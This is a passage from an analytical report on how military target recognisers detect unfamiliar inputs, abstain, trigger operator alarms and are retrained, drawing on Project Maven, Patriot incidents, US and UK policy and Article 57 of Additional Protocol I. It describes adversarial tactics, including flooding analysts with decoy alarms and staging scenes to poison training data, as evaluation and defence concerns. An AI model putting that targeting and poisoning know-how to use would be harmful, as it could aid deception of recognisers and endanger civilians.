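No training algorithm can produce a detector that works well whatever turns up. Suppose a tenth of the familiar images show T-72s under camouflage nets. In one possible war, the enemy's new launcher looks nothing like them, while in a second, the launcher under its own net produces exactly the same image. The training data contain no launchers, so they are identical in both cases, and adding more pictures of T-72s would not change that. The algorithm must therefore produce the same detector for both wars. If the detector accepts netted vehicles as familiar, it misses every launcher in the second war. If it flags them, it raises needless alarms on a tenth of the familiar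 images in the first.

Fang and colleagues prove that some impossibility results hold even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For standard fully connected networks, detection in this case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, so with enough examples a detector could memorise every possible familiar image and flag everything else. But a 128 by 128 pixel radar image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^39,457 possible versions, so the guarantee has no practical value.

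The positive results require limits on which inputs can occur. For example, detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. This condition holds for handwritten digits among radar images but not for an unknown tank among known tanks, which is consistent with the AFRL results with outlier exposure. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

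Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one sample size is enough for every permitted case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the case. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable. This result is encouraging for research but less useful to a buyer, who can't know in advance how many examples an unknown enemy vehicle will require. It also doesn't help a detector distinguish the launcher from a netted tank when the two look exactly alike.

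### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem lies in what the usual methods measure. A user wants to know the chance that an input x comes from somewhere other than the training distribution. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar ones, Bayes' rule gives:

P(unfamiliar ∣ x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x))

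Nobody knows p_out, the distribution of inputs outside the system's competence, in advance, so common detection scores do without it. Confidence measures how strongly the recogniser's output favours one known label over the others. Feature distance measures how far an input lies from the training data in the recogniser's feature space. A density model estimates only p_in, the distribution of the training inputs.

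The team shows where each substitute fails. A network trained to tell aircraft, cats and trucks apart reached 95 percent accuracy, but when the researchers showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 53.7 percent. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. A recogniser can also have low confidence on familiar photographs, because some contain several objects and so have several reasonable labels. Detectors based on confidence separated these from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60 percent.

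Sometimes the features contain the necessary information, but the detector has no way to select the useful ones. When Li and colleagues used knowledge of the unfamiliar images to pick the most helpful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A military that tunes its detector on captured decoys could likewise make it worse at flagging a new launcher as unfamiliar.

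They also tested popular remedies. Adding an "unseen" class worked only for things similar to the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards, porcupines and an unseen class made up of cups and skyscrapers put bottles and cans in the unseen class, but not hamsters or mice. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten points. In Inkawhich's four-vehicle test at 30 degrees, it lowered accuracy only from 82 to 81 percent, perhaps because only the small final classifier was trained that way. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the design, so a builder has to measure it.

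Li and colleagues found that adding a distance score to a confidence score helped on only some data sets. Dadalto and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from combining 14 scores.

One reply to the critique is that some low scores come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 32.6 percent. The supposedly unknown class, office memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1 percent.

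Balachandran suggests checking for this mistake by training a simple classifier with labels for both groups and comparing it with the detectors, which have seen only familiar data. If the labelled classifier is almost perfect but the best detector stays under 65 percent, the "unknown" class has probably leaked into the training data. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. When a class is new and hard, the labelled classifier is not almost perfect. In one clean test on messages about Macintosh hardware, it reached only 88 percent, while the detectors scored between 51 and 60 percent.

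Correcting the test did not remove the problem Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean settings, the labelled classifier scored between 87 and 100 percent, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. Balachandran presents the two findings as complementary.

The critique is strong on near misses, but detectors can still be useful. An imperfect substitute has value if it takes few resources to run and catches some dangerous inputs, and an AUROC of 84 percent on unknown vehicles is well above chance. The critique does mean that the absence of a warning can't be treated as proof that an input is familiar, especially when an opponent can look for inputs on which the substitute fails.

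### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A perfect answer to Li and colleagues' question would still not tell an operator what matters most, which is whether the recogniser is right. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer right or wrong, so there are four cases:

| | Recogniser is right | Recogniser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | It names a T-72 on open grassland, seen from an angle that the training set covers | It labels a good decoy as a real rocket launcher, because the decoy looks just like the launchers in the training set |
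| **Unfamiliar input** | It names a T-72 in the first snow of the war, because the outline is still clear | It labels a new type of launcher as a civilian truck |

A detector that measures unfamiliarity can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. It should raise an alarm for the snow-covered tank and the new launcher, but not for the tank on grass or the decoy. An alarm becomes less likely as the decoy becomes more realistic.

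Suppose a model gets 50 of 900 familiar inputs and 40 of 100 unfamiliar inputs wrong. A detector with an AUROC of 100 percent could flag exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs. It would catch 40 of the 90 errors and miss the 50 on familiar inputs, and 60 of its 100 alarms would be for correct answers. The error rate would fall from 9 percent across all inputs to 5.6 percent among those that pass, but more than half of the errors would remain even with perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs.

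The proportions change with the conditions. At the 30-degree angle in Inkawhich's test, many alarms would have been for unfamiliar images of vehicles that the recogniser could still name. Dadalto and colleagues call a change harmless if it leaves performance intact, and want detectors to focus on changes that reduce performance. Techapanurak and Okatani likewise consider the recogniser's accuracy on the latest inputs more important than whether those inputs are new, when known classes appear in new conditions.

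Confidence scores can help catch some errors on familiar inputs. If a half-hidden tank could be a T-62 or a T-72, a well-calibrated recogniser will have low confidence in either label, and an alarm is useful even though both types were in the training set. Li and colleagues count alarms on ambiguous familiar images as mistakes, which is correct if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but many of those alarms are useful to an operator who wants to avoid wrong identifications. Confidence scores won't help with the decoy, because the image contains strong evidence for the wrong label. Only another source, such as a heat sensor or a report from someone nearby, can reveal that error.

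### What an evaluator should ask for

The first request should be a test on near misses. For a vehicle recogniser, the supplier can leave out each known type in turn, retrain, and measure how often the detector flags the missing type. That type must also be missing from any pretraining images and from the examples that define "familiar", or the test will repeat the mistake with the memos. The supplier should report results for each type separately, because an average can hide a tank that is always mistaken for another. As with the held-out places above, even ten passes out of ten are limited evidence.

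The separate team recommended earlier, which tries to hide vehicles from the recogniser, should also attack the detector, using both decoys and disguises. Testing the detector on unrelated images is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), images altered to fool a recogniser scored closer to familiar images than butterflies or handwritten digits did, although the detectors' overall AUROCs stayed high. Scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input also overlapped heavily, so an operator who gets an alarm based on them has little idea whether a deliberate attack or an unusual scene caused it.

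The evaluator should withhold some unfamiliar test conditions until the supplier has finalized both the detector and its threshold. These should include at least one new place, one faulty sensor and one group of vehicles that nobody used for tuning. Lee and Kim's swapped vehicle groups show how much a result can depend on the choice of vehicles. If the supplier adjusts the threshold after seeing results from the withheld conditions, the evaluator needs a new withheld set.

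For each test, the evaluator should ask for the true alarm rate at a false alarm rate the unit can handle, and for the number of independent scenes used to measure it. The supplier should also report the share of the recogniser's wrong answers that triggered no alarm. In the example with 1,000 inputs, that share was 56 percent for a detector with a perfect AUROC.

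## Setting the alarm and deciding what happens when it sounds

Someone or something has to respond to every alarm, so a unit needs to know how many alarms it can handle before it chooses a detector's threshold. Suppose a recogniser sees 10,000 objects a day and 2 percent of them are outside its competence. The detector flags 90 percent of those 200 objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800. It raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, 670 in all, and misses 20 objects. Nearly three quarters of the alarms are false because familiar objects are much more common.

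Suppose the unit then moves to a theatre where half of all objects are outside the recogniser's competence, and the detector's two rates stay the same.

| | Forecast conditions | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Objects outside competence | 200 | 5,000 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 490 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 27% | 95% |
| Objects outside competence that raise no alarm | 20 | 500 |
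| Their share of all objects without an alarm | 0.2% | 9.5% |

In the new theatre, an alarm is more likely to be correct, but the lack of one is a much weaker sign that the system can handle the input. The workload also grows. If an analyst needs three minutes per alarm, 670 alarms a day take about 34 hours, which requires five eight-hour shifts. The 4,750 alarms in the new theatre would require 30 shifts.

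A more sensitive threshold may be worth the extra work in one theatre and not in the other. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent increases the share of unfamiliar objects it catches from 90 to 95 percent. Under forecast conditions, this adds 490 false alarms and catches ten more objects, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a miss is worth more than 50 checks. In the new theatre, it adds 250 false alarms and catches 250 more objects, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a miss is worth more than two checks. The unit would therefore want the sensitive setting in the new theatre, where it is also shortest of analysts.

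The number of alarms also helps show that conditions have changed. At the rates above, an alarm rate of 47.5 percent implies that half of all objects are outside the recogniser's competence, by the same arithmetic used earlier to estimate the share of missiles. This estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates, and a new viewing angle can set off alarms for vehicles that the recogniser still names correctly. The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic. At the 41 percent estimated earlier for unknown vehicles in radar images, the detector would miss 118 of the 200 objects instead of 20.

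### When a recogniser should refuse to answer

Abstention is a model's refusal to answer, with the case passed to a person or a fallback. The computer scientist C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived a rule for it from the costs. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention d. If the highest class probability is p_max, then answering with that class has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, while abstaining costs d whatever the object is. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p_max is greater than d, which gives Chow's rule:

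abstain if p_max < 1 − d

If a wrong identification is 20 times as bad as having an analyst check, d is 0.05 and the recogniser should answer only when its estimated probability of being right is at least 95 percent.

Errors in war are rarely all equally serious, but the reasoning still works. Suppose an object is either an enemy launcher, with probability p, or a civilian truck. Calling a truck a launcher carries a penalty of 100, calling a launcher a truck carries 10, and abstaining carries 1. Answering "launcher" then has an expected penalty of 100(1 − p), and answering "truck" has one of 10p. The system should answer "launcher" only if p is above 99 percent, "truck" only if p is below 10 percent, and abstain in between. An engineer can do this calculation, but the penalties are for a commander to choose, within the limits of the law.

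The penalty for abstaining, d, has to include the mistakes of whoever takes over. Human analysts were 84 percent accurate in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, mentioned earlier. If the penalty for using an analyst's time is 0.05 and the analyst is wrong 16 percent of the time, d is 0.21 and the threshold falls to 79 percent. When the system's confidence is above that threshold, passing the case to the analyst does more harm than good on average. Analysts may be less than 84 percent accurate on these cases, since the images a recogniser fails on are often blurred or half hidden and are hard for people too.

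Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. In the Air Force test, the recogniser's confidence was 90 percent, but it was right about a quarter of the time. If d, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2, the recogniser would answer under Chow's rule because the expected penalty for answering appears to be only 0.1. The actual expected penalty is about 0.75, nearly four times the penalty for abstaining.

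The rule also needs a correction for objects that belong to none of the known classes, because the recogniser's probabilities add up to one even then. Let q be the probability that an object is outside the recogniser's competence, and assume the worst case, in which the recogniser is always wrong about such objects. The chance that its answer is right is then roughly (1 − q)p_max. With p_max at 99 percent and d at 0.05, the detector's alarms in the example lead to these decisions:

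| Situation | q | Chance that the answer is right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast conditions, no alarm | 0.2% | 99% | Answer |
| Forecast conditions, alarm | 27% | 72% | Abstain |
| New theatre, no alarm | 9.5% | 90% | Abstain |

In the last row, the chance would stay below 95 percent even if the recogniser were completely confident, so it should stop answering. A builder who fixed q from the peacetime forecast would not discover this, because the recogniser would show the same confidence in both theatres and the detector would raise no alarm in either.

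### The trade between answers and errors

Raising the confidence threshold t leaves fewer answers, which should contain fewer errors. Researchers call this selective prediction and describe it with two quantities:

coverage(t) = P(confidence ≥ t)

selective error(t) = P(wrong ∣ confidence ≥ t)

Plotting one against the other for every t gives a curve, and a unit can choose a point on it. The figures below are invented, but the first column of errors follows the kind of curve a useful recogniser would produce.

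| Share of cases answered | Errors among answers, forecast conditions | Errors among answers, new theatre |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 39% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 40% |
| 95% | 8.8% | 41% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 42% |

When conditions match the forecast, a unit that can accept 4 percent errors may let the recogniser handle four cases in five. In the new theatre, refusing 60 percent of cases barely lowers the error rate on the rest, because the recogniser's confidence scores are as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

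Poor calibration does not always flatten the curve. If a recogniser's confidence is 99 percent whenever it should be 90, and 95 whenever it should be 70, it still ranks its answers correctly and the curve is unchanged. The unit then only has to move the threshold, which requires some labelled cases from the new conditions. No threshold will help if the ranking itself has failed. If the threshold is fixed in advance and 59 independent answers above it all turn out right, the unit can be 95 percent confident that the selective error is below about 5 percent.

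A recogniser can also have a low selective error while abstaining on every case that matters. If launchers make up 5 percent of vehicles and the recogniser abstains on all of them, it can still answer up to 95 percent of cases with very few errors. Testers should therefore report coverage for each vehicle type.

### Four responses to an alarm

Once the system abstains, it can hand the case to a person, switch to a simpler mode, wait for more data or break off.

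| Response | Time | Communications | Staff | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a person | Seconds to minutes | A two-way link that can carry an image | Enough reviewers for the busiest hour | Reviewers trust or dismiss alarms by habit, or the enemy jams the link |
| Use a simpler mode | Almost none | None | None during the mission, but testers beforehand | The simpler mode shares the fault or is less selective |
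| Wait for more data | Seconds to hours | None for the system's own sensor | Few | The target leaves, or new views repeat the mistake |
| Break off | Almost none | None | Someone to plan another attempt | A real threat gets through, or the enemy learns to cause alarms |

A person can use information that the recogniser lacks, such as a radio report that friendly troops have just entered a village, but the alarm has to leave them enough time to respond. If an operator needs 40 seconds to look, decide and reply, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1.1 kilometres in that time. The alarm must therefore sound more than 1.1 kilometres from the target, where the vehicle may be only a few pixels wide. There must also be enough analysts for the busiest periods. If half of the day's 670 alarms come during one hour of heavy fighting, clearing them in that hour at three minutes each takes 17 analysts,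 rather than the five calculated from the daily total.

An analyst who finds that nearly three alarms in four are false will start to dismiss them quickly. If analysts dismiss 30 percent of the 180 correct alarms, they miss 54 more objects a day, which raises the daily total from 20 to 74. The opposite habit is to assume that an object without an alarm has been checked. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) points out that safeguards can weaken an operator's oversight in this way, which is known as automation bias. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) identifies stress and shortened timelines as further causes of unreliable human decisions. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control, as reported in *AI military targeting may move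 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

A unit can measure these habits by mixing in images whose correct labels it already knows and counting how often analysts get them wrong. It can also have analysts name an object before they see the recogniser's label. Both steps take time, and the second may not be possible when a missile is a minute away.

Handover also depends on a working link. Remote operators still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, which gives both sides a strong reason to jam the control signals and to build weapons that work without them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Russia's V2U munition can work without a radio link. The builder of any weapon that refers uncertain decisions to an operator must decide what the weapon does when no reply comes. If it is built to attack anyway,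 an enemy's jamming removes the human check when the identification of the target is most uncertain.

A system can fall back on a simpler mode that doesn't need the link. A recogniser that can't identify the type of tank can still report "tracked vehicle", which is enough for a count. A drone can stop searching for targets and only follow the one an operator has already chosen. But simpler modes can also be dangerous. A missile that falls back on stored coordinates will hit whatever is there now. Patriot's hand-written rules were simple, and they too contained a forecast. Crews need to know which mode is active. The second Patriot shootdown, described earlier, happened partly because a battery was in automatic mode.

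Waiting for more looks at an object works well when the problem is a poor view. Suppose the object is equally likely at first to be a launcher or a truck, and each independent look that favours the launcher is four times as likely if the object is a launcher. One such look raises the probability of a launcher to 80 percent, two raise it to 94 percent and three to 98.5 percent. The Tornado's classification would probably have changed if the Patriot crew had waited. When the vehicle is unfamiliar, though, the looks are not independent, and the system may repeat the same mistake with rising confidence. Waiting is also dangerous if the object is a real missile heading for the battery.

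Breaking off an engagement requires neither a communications link nor an analyst, and it usually protects civilians best when a weapon is searching for targets. If an air defence battery breaks off, however, the incoming missile may hit its target. Builders therefore can't use one safe state for every system, and the same system may need different safe states for different missions.

### An enemy who wants the alarm to sound

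When an alarm makes a weapon break off its attack, a disguise can protect a vehicle just by looking strange, which is much easier than making the recogniser miss the vehicle, as the disguises in earlier sections do. Striped paint that no longer fools the recogniser could still protect a truck by making the detector flag it.

The enemy can also overload the analysts with alarms. Suppose a unit can check 700 alarms a day and normally gets 670, of which 180 are correct. The enemy sets out 1,000 cheap, odd-looking objects, and the detector flags 900 of them. The unit now has 1,570 alarms and can check 45 percent. If it picks them at random, it checks about 80 of those 180 correct alarms and misses the other 100. Lowering the detector's sensitivity would reduce the load, but the detector would also miss the vehicles that the enemy wanted to hide.

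Some design choices limit the damage. An alarm about one object should stop action against that object and leave the rest of the system running. Cases that nobody has time to check need a default response set in advance. Analysts can first review the alarms where a mistake would do the most harm, instead of taking them in order of arrival. The separate team that tries to hide vehicles from the recogniser should also try to cause as many alarms as possible on the same budget, since a detector that is hard to evade may be easy to set off.

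### What American and British policy require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

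The directive therefore provides for both breaking off and handing over to an operator, but it sets no alarm rate and does not mention detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Its requirement to stop also has the weakness of Chow's rule. A weapon that classifies a bus as a launcher with high confidence detects no breach of its limits, so it does not stop or hand over.

The directive requires the services to monitor changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, who must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime also covers changes in "data inputs". Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. The exemption covers much of what air defence systems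 do, including the kind of work in which the Patriot shootdowns happened.

The policy also does not treat abstention as always desirable. Its definition of failure includes decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations, but it states that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that abstains too often would be useless, even if it were safe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is also flexible, with no single level set for every weapon.

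The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that identifies vehicles in drone video and passes a list of targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would make sense for a recogniser, because its error can be decisive long before anything is launched.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Just Security noted that the update was still pending in late July. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

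A Senate committee approved a bill that would write the existing review process into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require means for operators to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how systems select targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses. That data would give builders a record of alarms that should have sounded, which they now lack. The House committee's version was less specific, and the bill's prospects were uncertain in the summer.

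Britain's Ministry of Defence published its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It puts into practice five principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The 2022 policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. If people rely on preset limits, the stated operating conditions become part of the human control, and a weapon that can't detect when it has left those conditions is no longer under that control. The government can change its policy without new legislation, so a buyer has to confirm which version is in force when the system enters service.

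### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attack must be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules still apply in their original wording. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to cancel or suspend binding on all states as customary law.

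An alarm alone does not make it apparent that a target is civilian. In the first example, 73 percent of alarms concerned objects within the recogniser's competence, and many of the rest might be new enemy equipment. But an alarm weakens the identification on which the attack relied, so another check is needed if feasible. Under the treaty, people are also presumed to be civilians in case of doubt, and the same presumption covers objects normally in civilian use, such as houses and schools. A commander therefore can't set a weapon to fire despite doubt by giving little weight to mistakes.

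When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, once a jammer has cut the link to a weapon in flight, the weapon's operator may no longer have the duty. The remaining safeguards would then be the decision whether to launch a weapon that could lose contact, and whatever the weapon can do on its own.

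The UN talks have not yet changed these duties. In 2019, participating states affirmed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but as a guiding principle, not a treaty rule. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Most wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to those two countries' opposition. A builder whose system enters service in 2027 will have to follow existing law.

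### Can a machine that abstains meet these duties?

Some people think designers can build the necessary checks into a weapon. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), this argument complicates any definition of human oversight. Article 57 does not specify who or what must suspend an attack. A weapon that breaks off within a tenth of a second of detecting a red cross on a roof has suspended the attack, perhaps faster than any operator could. It can do so with its link jammed, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Spazian and colleagues lend this view limited support. They find that some autonomy in specific tasks under specific conditions could be lawful, provided militaries apply the law strictly throughout the weapon's life. They consider a system that carries out every step of a mission alone probably unlawful, as well as technically infeasible.

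The opposing argument is that stopping when an alarm sounds fulfills only part of the duty. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowing why the target matters, which a camera can't show. The most dangerous errors also raise no alarm. If the weapon misclassifies an ambulance as a launcher and its detector doesn't flag the image, the mistake hasn't "become apparent" to the weapon, although a person looking at the same image might have seen it. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, wants more specific rules so that human oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

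The two sides also disagree about who is responsible for the errors that get through. The inevitable but unforeseeable failures that Holland Michel describes create what Spazian and colleagues call a paradox. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a specific fault that nobody could foresee, yet everyone knows that such systems fail, and that may be reason enough to expect harm. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions determine more of the outcome as systems become more autonomous, and that developers are responsible for what their systems do.

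The case for a machine that can abstain is strongest when it adds a way to stop an attack that people have already verified, and weak when people rely on it instead of verifying the attack themselves. Detectors miss too many unfamiliar vehicles for the lack of an alarm to count as a check. Test results also make the paradox less severe. A commander who has seen that a detector misses half of all new vehicles can't call the next miss unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which vehicle it would be. The commander can still limit the weapon to a stretch of front where reconnaissance has found no civilians, and to the hour after the reconnaissance.

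## Retraining after first contact

Abstention and limits on where a weapon may operate reduce the harm a recogniser does in unfamiliar conditions, but to make it more accurate, engineers have to retrain it on images from the war itself. The fullest public account of a military doing so is in Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for detecting objects in drone video.

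### Project Maven's accuracy in three theatres

Special operators in Somalia were among Maven's first users. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It later proved helpful at times, such as during a raid when it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

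Manson told The Wire China that the recognisers eventually became good enough to use in desert conditions. When the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, they failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The recognisers also couldn't pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing battle damage.

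The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the recognisers. The scores began to recover. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), whose transcript is machine-generated, Manson speaks of retraining "overnight", but she told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both are possible if each round of retraining took a night and the recovery took many rounds. By May, Kraus reports, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", with 267 on the busiest day. That figure doesn't show how many of the points were correct.

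Manson gives no score for the retrained recognisers. Even a high score would prove little if the test images showed the same column of tanks as the training images.

The 2024 Pentagon figures given earlier, about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, suggest that snow was still a problem. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, describes them as rates for identifying tanks and says Maven's rate drops to 30 percent in snow, whereas Air Force Times applies the figures to objects in general and to bad conditions of all kinds. If the Pentagon tested the models in use at the time, two years of retraining had not solved a problem that appeared in the first weeks of the war.

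These numbers can't safely be compared, because "accuracy" in a briefing could mean either precision (the share of detections that are right) or recall (the share of objects found). The Somalia figure measures precision. The accounts of the Philippines and Ukraine don't specify which measure they use, and there is no figure for the desert, so the size of the fall is unknown. Manson says the team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Neither article explains how the Pentagon later arrived at 84 percent.

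Outsiders can't check the figures, because the test data are not public. Maven's budget is classified, and for years the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, but Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether some sources gave her a curated view. People inside a programme have little reason to invent failures, so the large drops are believable even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

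### From new images to a working model

Retraining has five steps: collecting images, labelling them, training, retesting and distributing the new model. Each can take longer than the computing itself.

Permission can delay collection as much as a shortage of cameras. When Maven began, the military had several years of stored drone video, but the team couldn't make it work with current systems. The team had to persuade other parts of the military to share new footage, such as video from helicopters. A builder can agree on this kind of sharing before a war. The new data also has to include frames in which the old recogniser found nothing. If the recogniser finds 30 of 100 vehicles in snow and engineers keep only the frames with detections, the new training set will contain the 30 easiest vehicles and none of the 70 it missed.

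People then have to label the images. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The programme then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Labelling can still be quick if trained people are available. At one minute per image, ten people could label 5,000 images of a new vehicle in a little over eight hours.

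Random labelling mistakes are fairly easy to notice because they lower the test score. If one test label in ten is wrong, a model that chooses correctly between two classes 95 percent of the time will score only 86 percent. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the labellers mark every turretless tank as intact, the model will learn to do the same, and a test labelled by the same people will count its answers as correct. Finding the error requires better information, such as a report from troops who have seen the wreck.

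An enemy can also plant data. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* describes volunteers searching Telegram and other social media for pictures of Russian vehicles, and Russia can post pictures there too. It could also stage scenes for Ukrainian drones to film. For example, an army could paint a yellow cross on its wrecked tanks for a month. Labellers would mark the tanks as destroyed, and the model would learn to associate the cross with destroyed tanks. The army could then paint crosses on working ones. Checking the labels would not reveal this, because they would all be correct. Engineers could find it by adding markings to test images or removing them, and seeing whether the model's answers change. For pictures from the internet, they can also record each source and check whether leaving it out of training changes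 the model's behaviour.

During training, a model can lose skill on older conditions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If all the new examples show snow, the loss contains no penalty for getting worse on grassland. The figures below are invented, but show how retraining on snow alone could help in January and do harm in April:

| | Before retraining | After retraining on snow alone |
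|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on snow | 30% | 75% |
| Accuracy on grassland | 80% | 50% |
| January, with snow in 90% of images | 35% | 72.5% |
| April, with snow in 10% of images | 75% | 52.5% |

The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that training minimises

(1 − λ) L_new + λ L_old

where L_new and L_old are the average losses on new and old images, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the old ones count. A high λ protects old skills but slows the learning of new ones. The builder also has to decide which old images are still useful. Last summer's grassland will come back, but a tank without a cage may not.

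Another remedy is to keep several small models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian teams got much better accuracy from small models, each made for one kind of footage, than from a single general one. Retraining a winter model can't damage a separate summer model. But a person or a program has to choose the right model for each flight, and a wrong choice would again leave a model working on footage it wasn't trained for.

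A retest should cover the old conditions as well as the new ones. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, keeps a validation set that doesn't overlap with its training data. It includes examples of a given tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. Once a vehicle is in the training set, it should no longer set off the detector's alarm. The detector also needs a new threshold, because the old one may no longer produce the alarm rate the unit planned for.

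The Americans have struggled to distribute algorithms. Bateman and Manson discuss an attempt to run Maven's algorithms on board drones. The algorithms always arrived late and were hard to fit to many different aircraft, and some drone companies said their own software was good enough.

The Ukrainian system Zvook uses a network of microphones to identify drones and missiles by sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples, according to CSIS, and then updates every station remotely. Updating is easier for Zvook because its stations stay in one place and have a data link. A drone packed in a crate near the front may need someone to update it by hand, so several versions of a model may be in use at once, and crews have to know which one they have.

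### A race between decay and retraining

Suppose a newly trained recogniser is 80 percent accurate and loses 5 points a week as the enemy and the season change. If engineers replace it every four weeks with a fully up-to-date model, accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent between replacements and averages 70. If they replace it every 12 weeks, accuracy falls to 20 percent and averages 50.

No model is fully up to date when it arrives, because labelling, training, testing and distribution all take time. Let A be the accuracy on fresh data, r the weekly loss, T the number of weeks between replacements and L the number of weeks from recording the images to using the model. Then:

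average accuracy = A − r(L + T/2)

| Replacement | No delay | One-week delay | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 weeks | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Every 12 weeks | 50% | 45% | 35% |

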